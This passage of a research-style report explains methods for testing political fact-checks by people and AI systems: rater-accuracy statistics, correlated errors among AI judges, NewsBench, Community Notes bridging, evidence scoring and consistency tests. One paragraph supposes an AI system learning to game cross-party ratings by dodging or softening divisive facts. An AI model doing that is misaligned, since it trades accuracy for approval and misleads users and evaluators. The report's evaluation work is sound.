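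These numbers only illustrate the method, because the real verdicts had three categories. If mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong categories, the same agreement rates would imply that the fact-checkers were about 75% accurate and the AI about 73%. In practice, mistakes probably fall more often in the middle category.

The estimates are also imprecise. In the two-answer version, the fact-checkers' agreement rate has a seven-point margin of error, so each fact-checker's accuracy could be anywhere from 61% to 79%.

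### The Dawid–Skene method on ten claims

That calculation gives every fact-checker the same accuracy. A method that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 estimates a separate accuracy for each rater, along with the answers themselves. Here are ten invented claims with verdicts from three fact-checkers:

| Claims | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | False | False | False | False |
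| 4, 5 | True | True | True | True |
| 6 | True | False | True | True |
| 7 | False | True | False | False |
| 8 | True | True | False | True |
| 9 | False | False | True | False |
| 10 | False | True | True | True |

To keep the arithmetic short, assume that true and false claims are equally common and that each fact-checker is equally good at judging both.

1. Guess the answers. The majority verdict is a reasonable start, so claim 10 is True for now.
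2. Estimate each fact-checker's accuracy. A matches the guessed answers on nine of the ten claims, and B and C each match on eight. Their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 80%.
3. Revise the answers. On claim 10, either A is right and the others are wrong (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036), or A is wrong and the others are right (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064). The chance that A is right is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.064), or 36%. The same calculation gives a probability for every other claim.
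4. Repeat. Estimate the accuracies again, now counting A as 36% right on claim 10 and B and C as 64% right, then revise the answers again.

Over the next three rounds, the chance that A is right about claim 10 rises to 45%, 49% and 52%. It eventually settles at 72%, so the final answer is False even though two of the three fact-checkers said True. The final accuracy estimates are 95% for A and 72% for B and C.

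A gets more weight because it agrees with B and with C on seven claims each, while B and C agree with each other on only six. If errors are independent, the best explanation is that A is usually right and B and C make more mistakes.

The full method also estimates how common true claims are, and it estimates a separate error rate for each rater on each possible correct answer. It can therefore allow for a fact-checker who rarely says True, but it needs far more than ten claims to make these extra estimates.

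### When raters make the same mistakes

Now change the example so that A is right about all ten claims. B and C rely on the same outdated statistics and make the same three mistakes, and each makes one further mistake alone. B and C now agree on eight claims, while A agrees with each of them on only six. The same method gives:

| Fact-checker | Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
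| A | 100% | 63% |
| B | 60% | 89% |
| C | 60% | 89% |

It also assigns a 97% probability to B and C being right on each of the three claims they both got wrong. Adding more claims would not help if B and C kept relying on the same statistics.

No statistic calculated from the verdicts alone can fix this. If B and C had been right on those three claims and A wrong, the table of verdicts would be the same. The political version of the problem is Uscinski's objection that fact-checkers may agree because they share biases.

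When fact-checkers agree only 59.3% of the time, even a small correlation between their errors affects the estimate of their accuracy. In the two-answer calculation, a correlation of 0.1 lowers that estimate from 72% to 65%. If the correlation were 0.19, fact-checkers who were right only half the time would agree just as often.

AI systems that learn from published fact-checks, or find them in a search, make the problem worse. Suppose the fact-checkers' errors are independent, but the AI has learned some of each one's mistakes, so its errors correlate with theirs at 0.1. Agreement of 57.9% would then imply that the AI is right about 58% of the time, instead of the 68% implied if its errors were independent too. Adding such a system to a panel would also count some of the fact-checkers' mistakes twice.

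Researchers sometimes try to measure shared errors among AI judges by comparing the judges with an outside reference set. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) points out that if the people who built the reference set have the same biases as the judges, the estimate will be wrong with no sign of it. Fact-checkers' verdicts could easily have this problem when used to assess an AI system trained on their articles. The paper proposes a correction, but every real panel in the study failed the preliminary test for using it.

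### How often AI models share errors

Asking several AI models instead of one doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

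This distorts tests that use one model's answers to grade another's. Kim and colleagues found that an AI judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were mistaken.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority verdict of 100 people served as the reference. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

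independent votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as its best member (71.8%). Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

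The Dawid–Skene method reached 70.7% accuracy with the panel, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. On another of Kohli's datasets, it did slightly better than the majority (89.5% against 88.7%).

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, since the reference was a majority vote. But Kohli again found that the models were worth about two independent votes on a task with fixed answers. Panels of ten people were worth roughly four to six independent votes on the sentence tasks, so people's errors were also related, though less than the models' were.

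More recent results on other subjects look similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user without an answer key would not know which model to believe.

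*CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that individual AI judges agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with one another, with a kappa of around 0.8. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and they rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. An AI fact-checker could similarly reject accurate statements that use an unusual but defensible definition.

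### Finding some shared errors through contradictions

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They gave models pairs of statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, and if two models accept both, they share an error.

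The method combines the models' verdicts with the fact that two contradictory statements cannot both be true, which gives a minimum rate of shared error. In tests on 15 openly available models, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11% were.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether pairing models from different families helps. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the average correlation between their errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. That share also depends on how often each model errs. If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false statements, they will both accept 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, and 5% if their errors overlap as much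 as possible.

A developer could test two systems on a political claim by asking two separate questions: whether the salaries of members of Congress rose in 2022, and whether they stayed the same or fell. If both systems answer yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake, because the two answers contradict each other. If both answer yes to the first and no to the second, their answers are consistent but wrong, and only evidence about the salaries can expose the error.

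## Testing verdicts with expert panels, cross-party ratings and evidence

Statistics on verdicts alone can't reveal a mistake that fact-checkers and AI systems share. To find one, researchers need other information, such as the reactions of people on both political sides, the evidence behind each verdict, or official figures published later. A wrong verdict can pass any one of these tests but is less likely to pass them all.

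### An expert panel with written rules

An expert panel measures whether a system's answers meet a standard that experienced professionals have agreed on. NewsBench, which Wilde and colleagues built at Forum AI, tests whether answers about the news rely on good sources, contain false claims or favour a political side. Its experts work in two tiers.

The first tier consists of senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders. In interviews, they described how they judge political information, and the researchers turned their answers into written guidelines. The second tier consists of specialists, such as a political economist at a think tank or a reporter who has covered one subject for decades. They tried out the guidelines on examples, and the researchers revised the wording until agreement levelled off. For the final test, at least two second-tier experts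 judged each item separately, and a first-tier expert decided whenever they disagreed.

The researchers then wrote instructions for AI judges and adjusted those instructions until the judges' decisions resembled the experts'. The table shows how well the experts agreed with one another and how well the AI judges matched the experts' final decisions.

| What they judged | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI judge's match with experts (macro F1) |
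|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Whether a claim is true | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Whether an answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Which way an answer leans | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The experts agreed much more about neutrality than about facts, probably because they judged neutrality with a flowchart. The flowchart sorts each question into a type, such as factual, loaded or normative, and gives rules for that type. For a loaded question, for instance, the answer should correct a false premise without overcorrecting. Two people who follow the same detailed rules will usually agree, whether or not the rules are good. When judging factual claims, each expert still had to decide how strict to be.

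Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree with their neutrality rules. They describe some of the principles, but the full flowcharts are proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether the rules treat loaded questions from the left and the right alike, or how much the results would change under other rules.

The low agreement on facts gives the first-tier experts a lot of influence, because one senior person decides the reference verdict when experts disagree. The researchers built the test set so that about 20% of its claims were unsupported. With that mix, two experts judging at random would disagree on 32% of claims (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). An alpha of 0.39 means the actual disagreement was 61% of that, or about one claim in five.

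### Four models on NewsBench

NewsBench has 3,135 questions. About half come from forums and social media, experts wrote a quarter, and AI generated the rest, partly to balance questions from the left and the right. Around 500 are replaced every month to keep up with the news. Four models answered all the questions with web search available. The results are from May 2026, and the four companies that made these models have all released newer ones since.

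| Model | Neutral answers | Answers with no false claim | False claims | Source quality (0–100) | Lean of non-neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 3.07% | 78.8 | 4.9 to 1, left |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 4.30% | 81.5 | 12.7 to 1, left |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 0.85% | 74.3 | 15.5 to 1, left |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 3.62% | 73.7 | 4.2 to 1, right |

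Claude cited the best sources, but 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim, so good sources don't guarantee accuracy. That percentage also depends on how many claims a model makes per answer. If 3% of a system's claims are false and the errors are independent, 26% of its answers will contain an error at ten claims per answer, and 46% at 20. Grok had a lower rate of false claims than Claude, but more of its answers contained an error, partly because it made 19 claims per answer compared with Claude's 17.

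GPT-5.5's lead on facts may partly reflect bias in the AI judge that checked the claims, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges tend to accept a wrong answer when they would have made the same mistake. NewsBench's published figures for the judge pool answers from several companies' models, so they don't show whether it favoured GPT-5.5.

The lean ratios cover only answers that failed the neutrality test, and they leave out failures with no clear direction. Claude's ratio of 12.7 left-leaning failures to each right-leaning one therefore does not describe its answers overall. Claude failed on 17.8% of questions, so at most about 16.5% of its answers leaned left and 1.3% leaned right. Grok has a much smaller ratio but failed more often, so up to 24% of its answers may have leaned right.

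A vague answer can do well on NewsBench's factual test without being accurate, because the test drops vague claims and counts ambiguous ones as true. A sentence such as "many analysts have concerns about the law" will almost never count as an error. A selective answer can also pass. If a chatbot said only that KFF put the possible insurance losses in Ohio at up to 580,000, the statement would be true but would leave out the lower end of the range. The neutrality test might catch this, but the factual score would not change.

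### How cross-party ratings work

Cross-party ratings measure whether people who usually disagree both find a text helpful. X uses them to decide which Community Notes to display, and the method is known as bridging. *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced it under the programme's original name. The program predicts each rating with a formula, which the explainer *Understanding Birdwatch* sets out:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

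- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is how lenient this rater is.
- iₙ is how helpful this note is, after allowing for everything else.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The program finds the values that best fit all the past ratings, without being given the raters' politics. The viewpoint scores still follow politics closely, with negative scores for left-leaning raters and positive scores for right-leaning raters. X uses iₙ as the note's score and displays the note if the score is high enough.

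Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, every rater is equally lenient with μ + iᵤ = 0.5, and viewpoints are either −1 or +1. Two notes each get 100 ratings:

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Simple average | fₙ | iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90, averaging 0.9 | 10, averaging 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Note B | 50, averaging 0.8 | 50, averaging 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.3 |

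Note A has the higher average, but only because most of its raters were on the left. The viewpoint term explains all of its support, so its score is 0. Note B gets 0.3 because politics can't explain its support. The real program also pulls every score towards zero, so a note needs a fair number of ratings to score highly.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that this design, after adjusting for viewpoint, gives careless and strategic raters as much influence on iₙ as other raters. They propose giving more influence to raters whose ratings respond more to a note's quality.

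### AI-written notes on X

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was justified and wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared the AI notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

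| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The AI notes did better with all three groups, but their advantage among right-leaning raters was only about half as large. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual notes and raters, the advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral raters and only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The evidence for an advantage among right-leaning raters is therefore weaker than it looks from the averages.

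X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes: 13.1%, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. An AI writer can start only after enough users have flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes). To make the comparison fairer, they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference.

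Even that overstates how often people noticed a difference. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time. They preferred the AI note in about 16% of cases and the human note in about 13%. The AI also skipped posts when it found too little evidence, so the comparison included only posts where it had found enough.

Of the human notes, 2.6% linked to Grok, so the comparison isn't purely between people and machines. The AI notes were longer and cited Reuters far more often. Their advantage was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

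### Acceptable to both sides, but is it true?

Li and Bakker conclude that AI can contribute high-quality fact-checking at scale. Their data show that raters found the notes helpful, but Li and Bakker did not have the notes checked for accuracy. They acknowledge that Community Notes puts agreement across viewpoints ahead of simple accuracy.

There is a good argument that notes supported by both political sides tend to be accurate. A false note that flatters one side will usually annoy the other, so requiring support from both removes many partisan errors. Notes must also link to a source that raters can open. When politically balanced crowds rate headlines, their ratings come fairly close to those of professional fact-checkers.

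But bridging can't remove an error that both sides believe. Democrats and Republicans both distrust Congress, so a note falsely saying that members had raised their own pay by 21% might appeal to both. If 80% of each group called it helpful, it would get the same score as Note B in the example above.

A true note can also get a low score. If a party's leader wrongly denies losing an election and most of his supporters reject a note correcting him, the program will count the other side's support as political and score the note low. Bridging is therefore least useful for testing the facts that most divide people by party, which are often the ones people most want checked.

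An AI system trained to score well on bridging might learn to avoid such facts, or to describe them so mildly that nobody objects. Its high ratings would then reflect tact rather than accuracy. The method also can't test a verdict of "true", because X doesn't display notes that confirm a post.

Researchers could measure how much this matters by having fact-checkers judge the accuracy of a random sample of displayed and rejected notes without seeing the ratings. If nearly all the displayed notes were accurate, bridging would be a good filter for accuracy. The share of rejected notes that were accurate would show how much accurate information the filter leaves out. Researchers should report the results by topic, since the two sides may rarely share errors about health but often share them about, say, how Congress works.

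### Scoring the evidence instead of the label

A system can reach the right verdict without using any evidence. In *Beyond Verdicts*, every claim misrepresented a scientific study. GPT-5 called 85% of the claims incorrect when it had no study, but only 75% when it had the full study and detailed instructions. Because all the claims were false, a system could score well by habitually answering "incorrect".

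Evidence-based tests are meant to prevent this by checking whether a system found the facts that justify its verdict. The dataset *AVeriTeC* did this for real-world claims in 2023. Annotators wrote questions based on each published fact-check and answered them using sources from before the date of the claim, never the fact-check itself. A system's verdict counts as correct only if the system also found adequate evidence.

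The hard part is deciding what counts as adequate evidence. The first version compared the words in the system's evidence with those in the reference evidence, which penalised good evidence that checked the claim in a different way. For example, to check a claim about drinking in South Africa, one person might look up the country's rank in Africa and another the litres of alcohol drunk per head. Both are reasonable, but the answers share few words.

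Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, replaced the word matching with a language model. It splits both sets of evidence into single facts and checks which facts in one set support those in the other:

recall = reference facts that the system's evidence supports / all reference facts

precision = system's facts that the reference evidence supports / all of the system's facts

Suppose a system is checking the claim that Congress gave itself a 21% raise, and the reference evidence contains four facts: salaries have not changed since 2009, the bill did not change them, House office budgets rose by 21%, and their new total was $774.4 million. The system reports the second and third facts and three others that the reference doesn't mention. Its recall is 2/4 = 0.50 and its precision is 2/5 = 0.40. The full Ev2R score combines these two numbers into one and weights the result equally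 with a separate model's confidence that the evidence leads to the reference verdict.

In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) scored a contest on recall alone, so that systems didn't lose points for useful background. A verdict counted only if recall was above 0.5. The system in the example would have scored nothing, although its two facts are enough to show that the claim is false.

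The new scoring agrees better with people than the old scoring did, but not closely. In the 2025 contest, it correlated at about 0.40 with human ratings of how much of the reference evidence a system had covered. In the previous contest, which used word matching, the correlation was close to zero. The old method also let a system raise its score by submitting the same evidence twice. The 2025 winning team rose from third place to first without a major change to its system, and *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) attributes part of the rise to the new scoring.

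### The newest evidence tests, and the claims they leave out

The successor to these contests tests claims that combine text with images. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, report that the winning system got 54.6% of claims right with adequate evidence. The automatic evidence score correlated with human ratings at only about 0.31, while two human raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.50. For the winning team's evidence, the correlation between the automatic score and human ratings was only 0.06 on one measure. The team submitted only text evidence, which raters often found sufficient, but some of the reference evidence included images.

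Other researchers have extended the approach. *TSVer* (2025) uses Ev2R to score the written justifications for verdicts on claims about statistics over time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) criticizes the usual benchmarks for supplying clean and complete evidence, and aims to test systems on degraded evidence instead.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traces each piece of reference evidence through the system to find the step that failed. When the system searched collections of about 50 Wikipedia passages, or a small file of evidence for each real-world claim, it found complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims. Most of its remaining failures to reach a verdict came from later steps. When it searched about 20 million passages, or full web archives, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking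 Systems?* similarly found that supplying the reference evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. The final verdicts alone would not show a developer whether to improve the search or the judgement.

Tests can also score the reasoning that connects evidence to a verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* breaks each explanation into the findings of the study used as evidence, their mismatch with the claim and the type of fallacy, then compares the result with an expert's explanation. GPT-5's reasoning matched the expert's on only 32% of claims, and Claude Opus 4.7's on 8%. But more than 80% of each model's lines of reasoning passed when the researchers also accepted other arguments that were grounded in the study, relevant and sufficient.

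The main weakness of these benchmarks for disputed political claims is how researchers build them. In AVeriTeC, a second annotator gives a verdict after seeing only the questions and answers. If it differs from the first annotator's, new annotators repeat the process, and if they disagree too, the researchers discard the claim. This makes the reference verdicts more reliable, but it removes many of the claims that would divide fact-checkers.

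Few of the remaining claims have mixed evidence. One example is a congressman's statement that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse gas emissions. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The reference verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Only 1.7% of the 2025 test claims had this label, and 4.2% had "not enough evidence". No system scored above 0.1 on either label, and some never used them. A system can lose at most about six percentage points by always answering "supported" or "refuted".

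A system can pass an evidence test and still be wrong if the reference evidence is one-sided. If the annotators had recorded only the fall in emissions up to 2017, a system that reported only that fall would have matched them perfectly. Cao and colleagues warn that their labels reflect the perspectives and biases of the journalists and annotators.

When fact-checkers disagree about a claim, a better test would pool the facts they all cite and score a system on whether it finds them, ignoring the grade it gives. On the Ohio healthcare ad, a system would get credit for finding Husted's vote, both ends of KFF's range and the fact that the number is a projection. Editors who disagree over whether the ad is Half True or Mostly True could use the same list. They would still have to agree on which facts are important enough to include, but that is easier than agreeing on a grade.

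### Do related questions get compatible answers?

Consistency tests compare a system's answers about the same fact to see whether it contradicts itself, and they need no reference verdict. Tests with mirrored claims instead compare how a system treats two political sides.

The simplest version is to ask a system about a claim and its negation, like the contradictory pairs that Gorbett and colleagues used. It also works with probabilities. If a system gives a 70% chance that members' salaries rose in 2022 and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that they did not, the two add up to 130% instead of 100%, so at least one is off by 15 points or more.

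Researchers have to write a claim's negation carefully. "Most Americans are conservative" and "most Americans are liberal" are both false if 40% are conservative and 21% are liberal, so the second is not the negation of the first. The correct negation is "it is not the case that most Americans are conservative".

Rating scales cause another problem. PolitiFact may rate a statement Half True if it is accurate but leaves out important context. The statement's negation is inaccurate, so False would be a reasonable rating for it, and the two ratings would not contradict each other. The test works best with yes-or-no questions about facts.

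Researchers can test whether wording changes a system's verdict by giving it paraphrases of the same claim. If a state's unemployment rate fell from 5% to 4%, it fell by one percentage point, or by a fifth. A system that accepts the first description and rejects the second has probably reacted to how large the change sounds. But "Congress gave itself a raise" and "members of Congress raised their own salaries" are poor paraphrases of each other, since the first could include office budgets. Before using a pair, researchers should check that readers from both parties think the two versions mean the same thing.

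Evaluators also need to know how often a system changes its verdict when it receives the same request again. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports that identical requests sometimes received different verdicts, possibly because of how the server stored earlier requests. If a system changes its verdict on 5% of claims when asked the same question twice, and on 8% when asked a paraphrase, only the extra three percentage points are evidence that wording matters.

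A system's explanation can also contradict its verdict. One claim in the same study was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions, and its written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check then found no evidence for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". A developer could catch such cases with a second program that compares the reasoning with the verdict.

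Passing a consistency test is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Claude Opus 4.7 judged a set of claims that were all incorrect. With the full study and detailed instructions, it gave each claim the same verdict in all three runs, but it called only 45% of the claims incorrect.

### Waiting for official data

Some claims are disputed only until the relevant figures are published. In a test based on later resolution, researchers ask a system beforehand how likely such claims are to be true and, once the data are out, check whether its probabilities match the outcomes. The system can't have learned the answers from published fact-checks, because the figures didn't exist when it was asked.

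The test has three steps:

1. Choose claims that a particular data release will settle, and write down in advance what result would make each one true.
2. Ask the system for a probability, and save it with the date and the version of the model.
3. When the data come out, calculate the Brier score.

*AVeriTeC* includes a hypothetical claim that would suit this test. Someone says that half of a population group had been vaccinated by 1 February, but the latest evidence shows 33% on 31 January. An annotator could reasonably infer that a 17-point rise in one day is unlikely. A system might give the claim a 2% chance, and the official count for 1 February would later show whether it was true. *AVeriTeC* discarded unverifiable statements about future events, so this test can cover claims that evidence-based benchmarks leave out.

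The Ohio healthcare ad is harder to test. Suppose a system gives the earlier estimate of a 39% chance that at least 490,000 people will lose their insurance. Its Brier score will be 0.15 if fewer people lose insurance and 0.37 otherwise, but neither result would show that 39% was a bad estimate. Even with 100 claims that a system rates at about 40%, the margin of error on the share that come true is about ten percentage points, so a useful test needs several hundred claims.

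The rule in step 1 must also name a specific release of the data, because official figures get revised. For example, the growth figures that President Trump called faked had changed in a scheduled update. A claim could be true according to the original figures but false according to the revised ones.

Claims that official data settle quickly are mostly about numbers such as jobs, prices and turnout, so doing well on this test is limited evidence of how a system handles a quotation or a misleading comparison. A system can also be right for a bad reason, for instance by always predicting that a politician's optimistic forecast will fail. Comparing it with a simple rule like this would show whether it is any more accurate.

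Many disputed claims will never resolve this way. A count can show how many Ohioans lost their insurance, but working out how many lost it because of the 2025 law requires an estimate of how many would have lost it anyway. Official data also won't settle what Ben Carson meant by "anyone", how much fraud it takes to "undermine" an election, whether anyone told Harry Reid that Mitt Romney had paid no taxes, or whether Congress deserves more money.

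When expert fact-checkers disagree about a claim, a developer can still test the evidence, the consistency of the answers and the reactions of people on both sides. The table shows which faults each test can detect.

| Fault | Expert panel | Cross-party ratings | Evidence score | Consistency test | Later resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factual error that experts would recognise | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | Only if answers conflict | If data settle the claim |
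| An error that experts and both parties share | No | No | Only if the reference evidence contradicts it | Only if answers conflict | If data settle the claim |
| A right verdict without good evidence | If experts check the reasoning | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| An important fact left out | If the rules cover omissions | If raters notice | If the reference includes the fact | No | No |
| Wording that favours one party | Yes, by the panel's own rules | Usually | No | No | No |
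| A verdict that changes with the phrasing | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Overconfidence about a forecast | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Only if probabilities conflict | Yes, over many claims |
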